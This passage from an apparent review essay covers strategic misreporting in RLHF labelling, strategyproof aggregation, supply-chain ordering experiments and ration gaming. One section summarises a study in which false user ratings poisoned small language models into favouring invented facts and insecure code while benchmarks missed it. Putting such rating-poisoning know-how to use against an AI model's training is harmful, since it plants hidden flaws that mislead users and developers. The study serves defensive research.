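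This worst case depends on the liar reporting a preference a hundred times as strong as that of any of the other hundred people. Each of them has a weight of 0.01, so under the Bradley–Terry model they would pick the accurate answer over the inaccurate one only 50.2% of the time. The proof therefore shows that one person can do great harm by pretending to care about something the others barely care about, but not that she can overrule a hundred people who feel strongly.

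Most developers pool everyone's comparisons instead of estimating weights for each labeller, but labellers can also gain by misreporting when their data is pooled. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes earlier work showing that ordinary reward learning on pooled data implicitly works like a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another option. Suppose three labellers prefer A to B to C, and two prefer B to A to C. A gets 8 points, B gets 7 and C gets none. If the two who favour B falsely rank C above A, A drops to 6 points and B wins with 7.

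Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, reach a more hopeful result for pooled RLHF. In their model, the finished system chooses between two answers about as often as the labellers did, instead of always giving the most popular one. The two labellers who favour B would then gain nothing by claiming to prefer C to A. B would still beat A 40% of the time, but the system would choose C over A 40% of the time instead of never, and both of them prefer A to C. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that pooled RLHF approaches strategyproofness if labellers always choose the answer they prefer and the training questions match those in use.

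Both conditions matter, and so does how the developer uses the scores. A labeller who mildly prefers A and would honestly pick it 60% of the time can increase her influence by picking it every time. An algorithm that pushes the model hard towards the highest-scoring answers comes close to declaring a single winner, which restores the incentive to lie seen in the Borda example.

### What strategyproof training costs

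Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, with *k* labellers, any strategyproof RLHF method can in the worst case lose at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the satisfaction that the best model would give. The loss is at least 80% with five labellers and 99% with a hundred. Collecting more comparisons doesn't reduce it, because it doesn't come from a shortage of data.

The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result on elections. A voting rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever gain by voting dishonestly. By the theorem, any strategyproof rule that can elect at least three different candidates must be a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favourite always wins. Kleine Buening and colleagues treat each possible answer as a candidate and each labeller as a voter. A strategyproof training method that picks a single answer is then a strategyproof voting rule, so it must either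 always pick the same labeller's favourite or choose between only two answers.

Suppose one of five labellers is a dictator, meaning the method always picks her favourite answer. That answer is worth 1 to her and nothing to the other four. A second answer is worth 0.99 to her and 1 to each of the others. The method picks the first answer, for a total value of 1, although the second would give 4.99. A method that can only choose between two answers also fails badly when all five labellers find both worthless.

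Choosing a labeller at random and following her wishes is strategyproof, but it doesn't avoid the loss either. Suppose each of the five labellers has a different favourite, worth 1 to her and nothing to the others, and all five share a second choice worth 0.99 to each. The method always selects someone's favourite, for a total value of 1, although the shared second choice would give 4.95.

These are worst cases, and real disagreements may be milder. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in their model, picking a labeller at random can also lose almost all the achievable welfare, for example when a few people feel strongly and the majority mildly disagrees with them. They then estimated people's preferences from real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers (2,387 annotators). In all four datasets, picking a labeller at random lost only a limited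 part of the achievable welfare. It left some of the chatbot annotators worse off than a model that chose answers at random would, but so did ordinary RLHF.

A similar obstacle applies to leaderboards. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) studies rules that combine voters' rankings into one. With at least five options and an even number of voters, no such rule can be strategyproof if it treats all voters equally and respects unanimous preferences. The theorem doesn't apply directly to Arena's leaderboard, because Arena's visitors compare two answers at a time and don't submit full rankings.

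### Mean against median

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assumes that voters may rank the candidates in any order. If preferences have more structure, a voting rule can leave voters with no reason to misreport. Suppose five people rate, from 0 to 10, how formal a chatbot should be, and each wants the result to be as close as possible to her honest rating. Those ratings are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8.

| | Ratings | Mean | Median |
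|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Last rater reports 10 | 2, 4, 5, 6, 10 | 5.4 | 5 |
| Last rater reports 3 | 2, 4, 5, 6, 3 | 4 | 4 |

If the developer uses the mean, the last rater gains by reporting 10, which raises the result to 5.4, closer to her ideal of 8. If the developer uses the median, she can't raise the result, because her rating is already above it. A higher rating changes nothing, and one below 5 moves the result further from her ideal.

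The others can respond to her exaggeration. If the ratings are averaged, the five reach an equilibrium when they report 0, 0, 5, 10 and 10. The mean is then 5 again, so nobody has gained anything, but the ratings now make the public look much more divided, with a standard deviation of about 4.5 instead of 2. As with inflated orders, the exaggerations may cancel out in the decision and still mislead anyone who uses the data for something else.

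Raters have no reason to exaggerate when a system uses the median rating, because the median ignores how far each rating is from the middle. If three people rate an answer 5 and two rate it 0, the median is 5, as it would be if the two had rated it 4. A developer who wants to know whether an answer badly upsets a minority would learn more from the mean, if the ratings are honest.

### The pessimistic median

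Kleine Buening and colleagues adapt the median to RLHF in a method they call Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a labeller's choices most probable. The method has three steps:

1. For each labeller separately, estimate her weights from her comparisons, and work out the range of weights that her choices leave plausible.
2. Take the median weight for each feature across all labellers. Since each labeller's weights are uncertain, this gives a range of possible medians.
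3. Choose the model that does best under the least favourable medians in that range.

In the example with one liar and a hundred labellers who care only about accuracy, the median weight on length stays at zero whatever the liar reports. The median weight on wit, which she does value, is also zero, so taking the median discards her real preference along with her lie.

The method escapes the (*k* − 1)/*k* result only because it makes extra assumptions. It assumes that the developer can adjust each feature independently. If answers can't become shorter without also losing references, a labeller may gain on one feature by lying about another, as Ann did. The method also assumes that labellers' values are weighted sums of features the developer already knows, and that each labeller's comparisons cover the whole range of models that training might produce. Ordinary guarantees for RLHF require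 good data only about the best model. This method needs wider coverage because a labeller who lies may be trying to steer training towards a different one.

If the developer could observe everyone's reported weights directly, the method would be exactly strategyproof. With a limited number of comparisons, a labeller can still exploit estimation errors, but her gain is at most of the order of

κ√(*d*/*n*),

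where *d* is the number of features, *n* is the number of comparisons per labeller, and κ is larger when her comparisons cover the possible models poorly. Four times as many comparisons halve this bound. The model's shortfall from the best possible one is at most of the order of

√(*d*/*k*) + κ\**k*√(*d*/*n*),

where κ\* measures how poorly the data cover the best model. Both formulas leave out constants and logarithms. The first term reflects the gap between median and mean, and it shrinks as labellers join, assuming that their weights come from a common distribution. The second reflects estimation errors and grows with every labeller.

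A developer who doubles the number of labellers therefore needs four times as many comparisons from each of them, or eight times as many in total, to keep the second term constant. With 100 labellers and 10 features, each labeller must judge 100,000 pairs before *k*√(*d*/*n*) falls to 1. The method may do much better in practice than this upper bound, but the guarantee is of little use for people who rate responses only a few times a year. The method's advantage is that it needs no payments, unlike schemes such as the one in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026), which rewards truthful workers with money or more influence.

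### Does one user among millions have a reason to lie?

All these results assume that a single rater can affect the outcome. If a million people rate answers on a scale from 0 to 10, and one of them reports 10 instead of 8, the mean rises by 0.000002, which is too little to give a selfish user a reason to think about misreporting. This is a good objection to applying the theory to thumbs ratings on popular topics, where most users presumably click without any plan.

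An honest rating has just as little effect as a false one, so this objection doesn't rule out misreporting. People who rate answers must do so out of habit or goodwill, or because they believe their ratings matter more than they do. If they believe that, they may also believe that a false rating would work. Users' beliefs about algorithms are therefore as important as their real influence. Researchers have examined these beliefs in an experiment with a music player, and others have tested how much a single user's votes can change a trained model.

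Paid labellers are a different kind of exception. A few dozen specialists may produce much of the data on a subject, so each has influence, and the theorems about small *k* fit them well. But most of them probably care more about getting paid than about how the model behaves, so they may have the least reason to use their influence dishonestly, even though they have the most influence over a shared model.

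Personalisation gives one user both influence and a motive, as in the game with the horror films, but she may still find the service hard to steer. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models users who can decide whether to start on something but not when to stop. Suppose a tempting kind of content holds a user for 30 minutes on average, and a kind she values more holds her for 10. To get an algorithm that maximises her time to recommend the second kind, she has to refuse the first more than two times in three, giving up some enjoyment each time. This is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead. Other users matter too, because the algorithm starts from data about them. Shirali also applies the model to chatbots that charge by use, where an engineer wants a quick answer but the company earns more from a long conversation.

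A user may have a reason to mislead even an AI agent that works only for her. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies two firms whose software agents learn how much to produce. Suppose the price is 100 minus total output, and each unit costs 50 to make. If both firms tell their agents the truth, each earns about 278. If one firm tells its agent that a unit costs 37.5, the agent produces more, the rival's agent learns to produce less, and the first firm earns about 313. If both firms lie optimally, each claims a cost of 40 and earns 200. The incentive to lie comes from the reaction of the rival's agent, so it would remain even if a firm's own agent pursued the firm's stated goals perfectly.

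**Rarely rated topics** weaken the objection for shared models. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' analysis, a labeller's influence over a question depends on her share of the labels for that question, not of all labels. If only 20 people rate answers about a small language or a rare disease, one who reports 10 instead of 8 raises their mean by 0.1. Her influence is smaller if the reward model also draws on ratings of similar topics, and greater if she can affect a feature that nobody else's ratings determine, which is how the liar in the worst case succeeded. Such topics may also attract raters with a stake in the answers, such as a company that sells a treatment for the disease.

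Coordinated groups can gain influence that their members lack individually. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) studies music fans who change their playlists to promote an artist, and concludes that one altered playlist has little impact but a large enough group has real power. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to several groups that try to steer the same classifier without fully knowing each other's sizes and plans.

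Acting as a group doesn't remove the original problem, since each member could drop out without changing the result. Members need some other motive, such as loyalty or protest, which fans, activists and employees of rival companies often have. The result isn't always harmful. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) gives conditions under which a majority that deliberately engages with content for a minority improves the minority's recommendations, leaves nobody worse off, and benefits the platform.

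## Controlled experiments with people and with trained models

In an experiment, a researcher can set the real demand and then measure how far people's requests depart from it. Suppliers and AI developers can rarely do this. Experiments can also test an assumption behind most of the theory so far, that people who distort a signal know they are distorting it.

### The beer game

The best-known ordering experiment is a board game that MIT developed in the late 1950s to teach management students. Four players run the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory in a beer supply chain. Each week, every player fills incoming orders from stock and orders more from the next player up the chain. Orders and deliveries take several weeks. Each case in stock costs the player $0.50 a week, and each case owed to a customer costs $1. Players may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what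 customers buy. Customers order four cases a week at first and eight from the fifth week on, but nobody tells the players this.

Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, collected 48 games and analysed the 11 with reliable records, covering 44 players, some of them senior executives. The factory's orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, a rise of 28 cases, which was seven times the 4-case rise in customers' orders. Orders then collapsed as unwanted beer piled up. On average, teams spent ten times as much as simulated players who used a simple ordering rule with the best possible settings. Sterman found those settings by testing many on the same pattern of demand, which players could not have known in advance, but this advantage hardly explains a tenfold difference.

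Sterman then looked for the rule that best described what players did. Most seemed to order what they expected to sell, plus a fraction of any shortfall in their stock. But when they worked out the shortfall, they counted only about a third of the beer they had already ordered but not yet received. One factory player ignored those orders and requested about two-thirds of the shortfall each week for three weeks before any of the beer arrived. The distributor's orders had risen from 4 to 20 cases, but the factory's rose from 4 to 50, and its stock eventually peaked at 69 cases.

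After the game, Sterman asked players to sketch what customers had ordered. Most drew a steep rise followed by a steep fall, and blamed the customers for their losses. The players had unknowingly caused the swings themselves, so their orders misled the factory although nobody meant to mislead it.

### Error, forecasting or distrust?

Lee and colleagues' forecasting model suggests a kinder explanation for the behaviour of Sterman's players, who didn't know that demand would settle at eight cases and so had some reason to expect more when orders jumped. In *Booms, Busts, and Beer*, Sterman (2015) accepts that some amplification is unavoidable. When demand rises, a firm's stock falls before extra supplies can arrive, so the firm must order more than it sells for a while to rebuild it. In his simulation, a sensibly run factory responds to a 20% rise in demand by raising its production starts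 by as much as 42%, then settles smoothly at the new level. Sterman's players raised their orders too far and then cut them too far, which he attributes to their neglect of beer already on its way.

In *Order Stability in Supply Chains*, Croson, Donohue and colleagues removed the need to forecast customer demand. Customers ordered four cases of beer every week, and the researchers told all players this and displayed it on their screens throughout. The game started in balance, so everyone could minimise costs by ordering four cases a week. Even excluding two extreme teams out of ten, factories ordered 19 cases a week on average, and one ordered 500 in a single week. The typical player took account of only 8% of the beer on its way to them.

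This result rules out uncertainty about customers as the cause, but players still had to guess what their teammates would do. Several wrote afterwards that they knew four cases was the right order but doubted that their teammates knew it, so they wanted some spare stock. This was a reasonable precaution for one player, but stock started at zero, so anyone who ordered extra left the next player up the chain short.

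Croson and colleagues then announced the best ordering rule to ten new teams. The median standard deviation of players' orders fell from 15.7 cases to 5.4. The announcement both taught players the rule and gave them a reason to trust each other, so it's hard to say which helped more. In a further experiment, 40 people each played with three computer players that always followed the rule. The median standard deviation of their orders was 1.7, compared with 3.9 for retailers in the original experiment, who also received steady orders from customers. Perfect play would have given zero. People therefore still make some errors when they have no other people to distrust, but these errors are small compared with the swings that four people produce together.

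The beer game has an important limitation as evidence about shortages, because nobody can gain a larger share by inflating an order. The factory can brew as much as it likes, and no two players compete for the same beer. Sterman and Dogan (2015), in *I'm not hoarding, I'm just stocking up before the hoarders get here*, used the version with constant demand and found that people hoard and inflate orders anyway. According to an MIT Sloan article on the experiment, 22% of participants placed orders more than 25 times as large as customer demand, even though they knew what that demand was.

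The cause of hoarding affects what a supplier should do about it. Sterman recounts that after Superstorm Sandy in 2012, a driver in New Jersey joined a half-mile queue for petrol with a tank three-quarters full. A limit on purchases should shorten the queue if such drivers are calculating, but if they are panicking, it may convince more people that petrol is running out. An AI provider that announces a new usage limit doesn't know which kind of customer it has either, and probably has both.

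### How far people inflate when supply is rationed

Other laboratory games do include rationing. *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Capacity Allocation Games with the Quantal Response Equilibrium* reports an experiment in which paid participants acted as two competing retailers, ordering from a supplier who divided scarce stock in proportion to orders. Participants inflated their orders, but by substantially less than in the theoretical equilibrium. Their orders moved closer to the equilibrium as they repeated the game, but might never reach it.

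The study explains the gap with a *quantal response* model, in which people choose better options more often than worse ones. Suppose a retailer would earn $2 more by inflating her order than by ordering honestly. In a common version of the model, she inflates with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2/β)), where β measures how prone she is to error. She inflates 98% of the time if β is 0.5 and 73% of the time if β is 2. She also allows for her rival's mistakes. If he inflates less than a perfectly rational player would, she needs a smaller order to protect her share.

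The earlier example with two retailers, in which a 90% chance of shortage led each to order 225 units instead of 75, therefore probably overstates how much real people would inflate their orders. But Chen and Zhao (2015), in *Decision Bias in Capacity Allocation Games with Uncertain Demand*, found that when retailers are unsure of their own demand, equilibrium theory overstates how truthfully they order. If this carries over to AI quotas, a provider who adopts a rule that makes honesty the best strategy should still expect some inflated requests.

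*Cognitive Hierarchy in Capacity Allocation Games* explains the differences between players by how many steps ahead they think. In the earlier example of 100 units of AI capacity, a smaller customer who needs 40 units and expects her rival to be honest asks for 53.3. If she expects him to anticipate this, she asks for 142.2. In the experiment, players ordered more when capacity was smaller, when they were more sophisticated, and when there were fewer retailers. Profits rose with sophistication up to a point and then fell, so a customer who thinks furthest ahead may do worse than one who thinks only a few steps ahead.

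The results on players' experience and numbers suggest that an AI provider should expect a handful of large companies that negotiate for capacity every few months to inflate their requests more than thousands of small customers who ask once. This is an inference from laboratory experiments, in which players had far less at stake.

Slow suppliers make ordering harder even for a retailer with no rival. In *Exploring Retailer's Ordering Decisions under Delays*, Villa, Gonçalves and Arango had engineering students in Colombia each run one retailer supplied by a computer. Demand rose by 20%, which the students knew, and the supplier added capacity gradually as unfilled orders built up. The cheapest strategy was to place a very large order immediately, so that the supplier would expand, and then quickly return to normal orders. The students' first large orders averaged about half the ideal size,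 but the students kept ordering too much for too long and then cut back too far. Average costs were about 4 to 20 times the minimum, depending on the delays.

Even the best strategy here would mislead a supplier who took the first order at face value. The students' strategy might mislead the supplier more, because weeks of high orders look like lasting demand. *Supplier Capacity Decisions Under Retailer Competition and Delays* found that people playing the supplier built too much capacity in response to retailers' inflated orders, yet still ran up costly backlogs. These participants did worse when capacity took longer to build, as it does with data centres.

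### A music player that claimed to learn

Cen and colleagues tested whether people adjust their likes, skips and listening time when they believe an algorithm is learning from them. They built a music player and recruited 750 people. They analysed data from 657, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved in extreme ways. Each participant listened to songs in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart each song.

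The researchers told half the participants that the player would learn their tastes and recommend new music to them at the end. They told the other half that the study was about the tastes of the general population. In the first session, everyone was supposed to behave as they would on a service such as Spotify. Before the second, the researchers told one group that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to listening time. They gave a control group no such information. In fact, the player chose every song in both sessions at random, so differences between the groups can't be due to better or worse recommendations.

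| Average change in the second session | Told that likes matter, against control | Told that listening time matters, against control | Promised recommendations, against not promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Songs liked or disliked | +2.9 | −3.0 | +3.6 |
| Skips within five seconds | No clear change | No clear change | +3.0 |
| Other clicks on the player | No clear change | No clear change | +6.9 |
| Listening time per song | No clear change | No clear change | Roughly a fifth shorter |

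Participants who believed that likes mattered rated 11.7 songs on average, about 1.8 times the 6.4 rated by those who believed that listening time mattered. The paper's abstract gives the ratio as 1.9. The difference came from one sentence of instructions, as the algorithm and the songs were the same for both groups.

Participants in experiments sometimes do what they think the researchers want, which psychologists call *experimenter demand*. Cen and colleagues give three reasons why this can't be the main explanation:

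- Each participant saw only one description of the study's purpose, and it didn't say which actions counted. Yet people who expected recommendations behaved differently, and even clicked more on buttons that no instruction had mentioned.
- People who learned that listening time mattered gave fewer likes and dislikes, although their instructions didn't mention likes.
- Age groups reacted differently. The promise of recommendations led participants under 35 to make 5.6 more quick skips, against 1.3 for older ones.

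The first argument is the most convincing. The second is weaker, because anyone told that listening time matters can guess that likes matter less, and a participant who only wants to be helpful would act on that guess. Cen and colleagues also cite changes in how much listening time varied from song to song, but these were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons (p = 0.06).

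If people respond to information about an algorithm because they want better recommendations, those who expect recommendations should respond more strongly. Cen and colleagues found no strong evidence of this. They suggest that people bring habits from real services, where they already assume that likes count most. That is plausible, but it means the experiment only partly supports the theory that users act with future recommendations in mind.

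Extra ratings may still be truthful. Someone who likes a song and clicks the button only because she thinks it counts is behaving strategically, but her rating is true and the algorithm learns more about her. The researchers didn't know which songs people enjoyed, so they couldn't count false ratings.

The evidence of misreporting comes from a survey after the experiment. One participant hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs up to hear more punk, explaining that "sometimes you gotta play along with the algorithm". Others withheld likes from songs they enjoyed to avoid getting too many similar ones, or used private browsing and extra accounts to keep some of their interests from being recorded. About 47% of participants reported strategic behaviour on services they use, 28% reported none, and the remaining answers were unclear.

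The 47% figure is rough. Cen and colleagues had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten sessions, and the share had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across sessions. The survey question also described examples of strategic behaviour, which may have prompted people to recall examples of their own. The figure includes anyone who behaves strategically at all, so the share of their clicks that is strategic could be far lower.

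The safest lesson for an AI developer is that if a chatbot starts telling users that their ratings shape future answers, the number of ratings may jump even though the answers are no better. The experiment is a weaker guide to how users would behave under usage limits, because nothing was scarce and the player was not a real product that anyone relied on. It also promised people personalised recommendations, so its results apply better to personalised features than to ratings that train one model for everybody.

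### Training models on false ratings

Cen and colleagues' experiment measured users' clicks, not their effect on a trained model. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested how false ratings affect a model trained on them. They simulated a user who could only write requests and rate the answers, mixed this user's ratings with ordinary ones from a public dataset, and trained small language models (about 7 billion parameters) on the combined ratings.

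In the main experiments, 200 of 2,000 ratings were false. After training, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal over the correct one 65% of the time, up from 5%. For false financial news, the share rose from 34% to 81%. A model trained on ratings that favoured insecure code wrote code with a particular security flaw in 60% of its answers to open-ended programming tasks. Scores on a general test of knowledge barely changed, so a developer who relied on such tests would not have noticed these effects.

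The effects were much weaker when the model had to answer factual questions in its own words. With up to 5,000 ratings, 40% of them false, it still gave its original answers about the animal and the financial news. With 10,000 ratings, half of them false, it repeated the false content 16% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ratings can more easily strengthen something a model already does occasionally, such as writing careless code, than teach it a new fact. Many strategic users want the easier kind of change, such as shorter answers or fewer refusals.

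The effect also depends on the training method. The main results come from KTO, which trains directly on positive and negative ratings. With DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, the corresponding figures for the invented animal were only about 11% on two-option questions and 5% on open-ended ones. Hillel and colleagues call the effects of the two methods comparable, but by their own figures DPO seems to have been considerably more resistant.

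A model trained on 100 false ratings about financial news mixed with 10,000 ordinary ratings still chose the false news 73% of the time. The number of false ratings mattered more than their share of the total. This seems to contradict the argument that one user among millions has no influence.

The ordinary ratings, however, came from a general dataset and mostly had nothing to do with the false claims. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this is why the ordinary ratings failed to cancel the false ones. The simulated user therefore supplied nearly all the ratings on the subject, the situation that Wojtowicz and colleagues' analysis identifies as dangerous. If thousands of honest users had also rated answers about the same financial news, they would have pushed the model the other way. The experiment shows how vulnerable a rarely rated topic can be, but it is much less informative about answer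 length or tone, which ratings on every topic affect.

The "single user" also submits an unusually large number of ratings, a hundred or more in support of one claim. A company that wants a chatbot to praise its product might do that, but someone mildly annoyed by long answers would not. Unlike methods such as the pessimistic median, the training gave every rating equal weight and set no limit on how much one person could contribute.

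Hillel and colleagues also trained their models directly on the ratings, whereas a commercial developer may filter them first or use them only to compare finished models. They acknowledge that they could not test commercial systems' safeguards. Training on ratings is plausible, since OpenAI used thumbs ratings as a training reward for the GPT-4o update. But that reward was one signal among several, so the percentages from these small models are a poor estimate of how much one user could change ChatGPT.

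## Order records from supply chains

Order records from real companies are a better guide than laboratory experiments to how much ration gaming matters in practice, because a company has to pay for the stock it hoards, while laboratory players risk only a few dollars. The records are harder to interpret, though, because a large order from a company that fears a shortage looks the same as one from a company with many customers.

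For two decades after Lee and colleagues named ration gaming as a cause of the bullwhip effect, the field evidence for it was mostly anecdotal. Bray and colleagues reviewed that evidence in 2019 and found no study that had measured the effect. Managers at IBM and Hewlett-Packard had suspected phantom orders but couldn't count them. The evidence from Cisco was a remark by its chief strategy officer: "We knew there were multiple orders. We just didn't know the magnitude." One researcher had looked for gaming in a Spanish supermarket chain and concluded that it was probably insignificant.

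### Runs on a warehouse

Bray and colleagues studied 73 hypermarkets in eastern China that order from one warehouse in Shanghai. Their data cover 3,251 store-level products, such as one detergent at one store, over 1,370 days from 2011 to 2014. Order and shipment records are missing for more than a year of that period because the company lost an Excel file.

Every morning, software recommends an order for each product, based on recent sales and similar information. The software doesn't use the warehouse's stock level, but the staff who place the orders see that figure on the same screen, and they change about 10% of the recommendations. Their bonuses depend partly on how rarely their products run out.

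| | Warehouse stock above its lowest tenth | Warehouse stock in its lowest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Share of orders the warehouse filled | 95% | 36% |
| Chance that a store ordered a product on a given day | 9.6% | 12.8% |

Stores ordered about a third more often when the warehouse was least likely to deliver. This was true of 60 of the 61 stores with enough data. Stores could easily predict shortages because warehouse stock fell at a steady pace, and they had good reason to worry because half of all shortages lasted at least five days.

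Stores might order more when warehouse stock is low without acting strategically. Strong sales empty the warehouse and also lead stores to order more, and a store whose order goes unfilled may order again. Bray and colleagues therefore adjusted for each store's own stock, for prices, and for sales in the weeks before and after, and left out days that followed an order. In all 16 versions of the analysis, stores were still about two to four percentage points more likely to order when warehouse stock was in its lowest tenth. The difference was largest for the products that the warehouse most often failed to deliver.

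The researchers also interviewed two store managers, who readily confirmed that their staff order when the warehouse runs low. The managers thought it would be negligent not to watch the warehouse's stock, and didn't consider the practice antisocial.

### Honest orders that still mislead

The warehouse filled orders in the sequence it received them, and it partially filled only 1.2% of them. A store that wanted 20 bottles of shampoo and ordered 40 would usually have received either 40 or none, so it had nothing to gain from exaggerating. In theory, a ranked allocation rule of this kind makes retailers order truthfully. The stores apparently did order only what they wanted, but they wanted more stock, and sooner, because they expected a shortage.

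Bray and colleagues call this an *inventory run*, by analogy with a bank run, and model it mathematically. In one example, a warehouse will receive no more of a product that will eventually go out of fashion. Each of 73 stores has one unit and expects customers to ask for four more before it does. A missed sale costs a store 3, and an unsold unit costs it 1. In equilibrium, each store keeps one unit and replaces it when it sells, until the warehouse is down to 365 units. At that point all 73 stores order five more each, which empties the warehouse.

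A store that stayed out of the run would find almost nothing left, so joining is its best choice. But the run leaves every store worse off. By the formulas in Bray and colleagues' appendix, each store's expected cost from that point is about 6.2, compared with about 3.5 if all the stores had kept replacing one unit at a time. The cost is higher because units that the warehouse could have sent to whichever store needed them may instead sit unsold on the wrong store's shelf.

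The real runs were much milder than this, but they expose a gap in the case for truthful allocation rules. Such a rule gets customers to reveal what they want, but what they want depends partly on whether they expect a shortage. If an AI provider stopped rewarding inflated quota requests, worried customers could still honestly request far more capacity than they would need if they trusted the supply.

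### How much of the bullwhip came from runs

At a typical store, the standard deviation of orders for a product was 4.9 times that of customer demand. Most of the extra variation came from order batching. One store in Jiangsu usually sold zero to two packs of a strawberry milkshake a day but received them in batches of nine or more.

No store in the data ordered without seeing the warehouse's stock, so Bray and colleagues had to simulate what such stores would have done:

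1. They estimated from the records how demand, store stock and warehouse stock change from one day to the next.
2. They assumed that stores minimise their long-run costs, and looked for the costs that best explained the orders in the records. By these estimates, missing a sale costs a store about as much as storing a unit for 48 days, and receiving a delivery costs as much as missing 27 sales.
3. They calculated how stores with the same costs would order if they couldn't see the warehouse's stock and assumed that it always filled the same share of orders. For one brand of sesame oil, that share was 80%.
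4. They simulated those orders and compared the resulting bullwhip with the real one.

| Increase due to runs | One product at one store | One product across all stores |
|---|---|---|
| Variability of shipments relative to sales | 6.2% | 7.5% |
| Variability of orders relative to demand | 10.6% | 19.4% |

The effect is larger on orders than on shipments because the warehouse can't ship stock it doesn't have. It is also larger in the total for all stores because they all see the same low figure and react at the same time, so their extra orders add up instead of cancelling out.

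These percentages are fairly small. If orders for a product vary 4.9 times as widely as demand, removing a 10.6% increase would bring the ratio down to about 4.4. The percentages also depend on the simulation's assumptions. Real managers who couldn't see the warehouse's stock would probably notice when several orders in a row went unfilled, and might start hoarding anyway. The finding that stores order more often when the warehouse runs low is more reliable, because it comes directly from the records.

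### Why ratings are harder to check

Bray and colleagues could separate runs from real demand only because the stores' tills recorded what shoppers bought. Sales understate demand when shelves are empty, so they treated demand as unknown whenever a store's stock was in its lowest tenth. Sales can also overstate need if shoppers are hoarding. But shoppers normally have no reason to mislead the warehouse, so their purchases are an independent check on the stores' orders.

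AI developers have no such check on ratings. They can look at whether a user copied an answer or came back the next day, but the same user produces these signals and may have the same reason to alter them. When ratings and usage disagree, a developer may not know which is more accurate.

### Forecasts that buyers don't keep

Companies can also mislead suppliers before they order anything. *An Empirical Analysis of Forecast Sharing in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* (Terwiesch, Ren and colleagues, 2005) tracked 3,031 planned purchases by one of the largest chip makers from 78 equipment suppliers between 1999 and 2001. The machines cost $1.4 million on average. The chip maker told suppliers what it intended to buy, sometimes two years or more in advance, but it made a binding order only three to six months before delivery, which was too late for a supplier to start work and still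 deliver on time.

The chip maker turned only 53.2% of these non-binding "soft orders" into firm ones. Inflated forecasts may explain only part of the shortfall, because the technology downturn began during the study, and a buyer may cancel because demand has fallen or because its existing machines are doing better than expected. Terwiesch and colleagues couldn't fully verify such explanations. They point out that suppliers can't verify them either, which makes inflation tempting.

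The stronger evidence is how the two sides reacted to each other. Suppliers that had recently faced more cancellations took longer to deliver the next machine. When the industry was busy, each extra percentage point of cancellations was associated with a wait about 1.6 days longer. The chip maker cancelled more soft orders with suppliers that had delivered late. Terwiesch and colleagues put this effect at 19 percentage points for each week of lateness, but they seem to have misread their own model, in which a coefficient of 0.19 corresponds to at most about five points.

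Distrust can therefore sustain itself, because a supplier that expects cancellations starts work late, and a buyer that expects late deliveries has more reason to exaggerate its forecasts. In *Measuring Imputed Cost in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain*, Cohen, Ho and colleagues studied a supplier in the same industry. They inferred from when it started work that it treated a cancellation as about twice as costly as a delay, which made it very cautious about starting on the basis of a forecast. AI providers that ask customers for non-binding estimates of next year's use could end up in the same position.

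None of this is evidence of duplicate orders, because the chip maker had only one supplier for each type of machine.

### Industries that smooth demand

The bullwhip effect is also less widespread than the best-known cases suggest. *In Search of the Bullwhip Effect* (Cachon, Randall and Schmidt, 2007) compared the variability of what American industries took in with that of their sales. Wholesale industries amplified swings in demand, but retail industries generally didn't, and neither did most manufacturing industries.

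Much of the difference comes from seasons, because companies are good at smoothing changes they can foresee and more likely to amplify unexpected ones. A toy maker that knows Christmas is coming can produce at a steady rate all year and build up stock, so its production varies much less than its sales. Cachon and colleagues studied 75 industries and found that 39 amplified changes in demand overall. When they removed seasonal patterns, the number rose to 61.

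Industry totals can also hide what individual companies do, because one company's surge in orders may coincide with another's slump. *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect* (Bray and Mendelson, 2012) therefore examined 4,689 public American companies from 1974 to 2008. About two-thirds of them amplified demand, even with seasonal patterns left in. The amplification averaged 15.8% of the variance of demand, but the median was only 6.7%, so a minority of companies with large swings pulled up the average. The average was also a third lower after 1994 than in the period up to then.

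These figures are a reason not to generalise from Pampers or LaserJet printers, since people write case studies about supply chains that have gone wrong. But they don't show how common gaming is, because they combine all causes of amplification. A company that smooths its production overall may still hoard during a shortage.

### Memory chips in 2025 and 2026

The boom in AI data centres has created the conditions in which theory predicts ration gaming, especially in memory chips. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), citing people briefed on the talks, reports that in October 2025 Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta asked the memory maker Micron for open-ended orders, offering to take as much as it could deliver at any price. Such an order may be sincere, but the supplier cannot learn from it how much the customer needs.

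Several people in the industry say that customers also order the same chips more than once:

- Jones (2025), in *Guys, can we please stop inflating orders?*, describes companies placing inflated orders with several suppliers after Samsung announced that it would stop making DDR4, an older type of memory. Jones is head of sales at a memory company and gives no figures.
- Zhao Haijun, co-chief executive of the Chinese chip maker SMIC, told Thairath Online or its sources that double booking had noticeably increased in each of the five earlier memory shortages he had seen.
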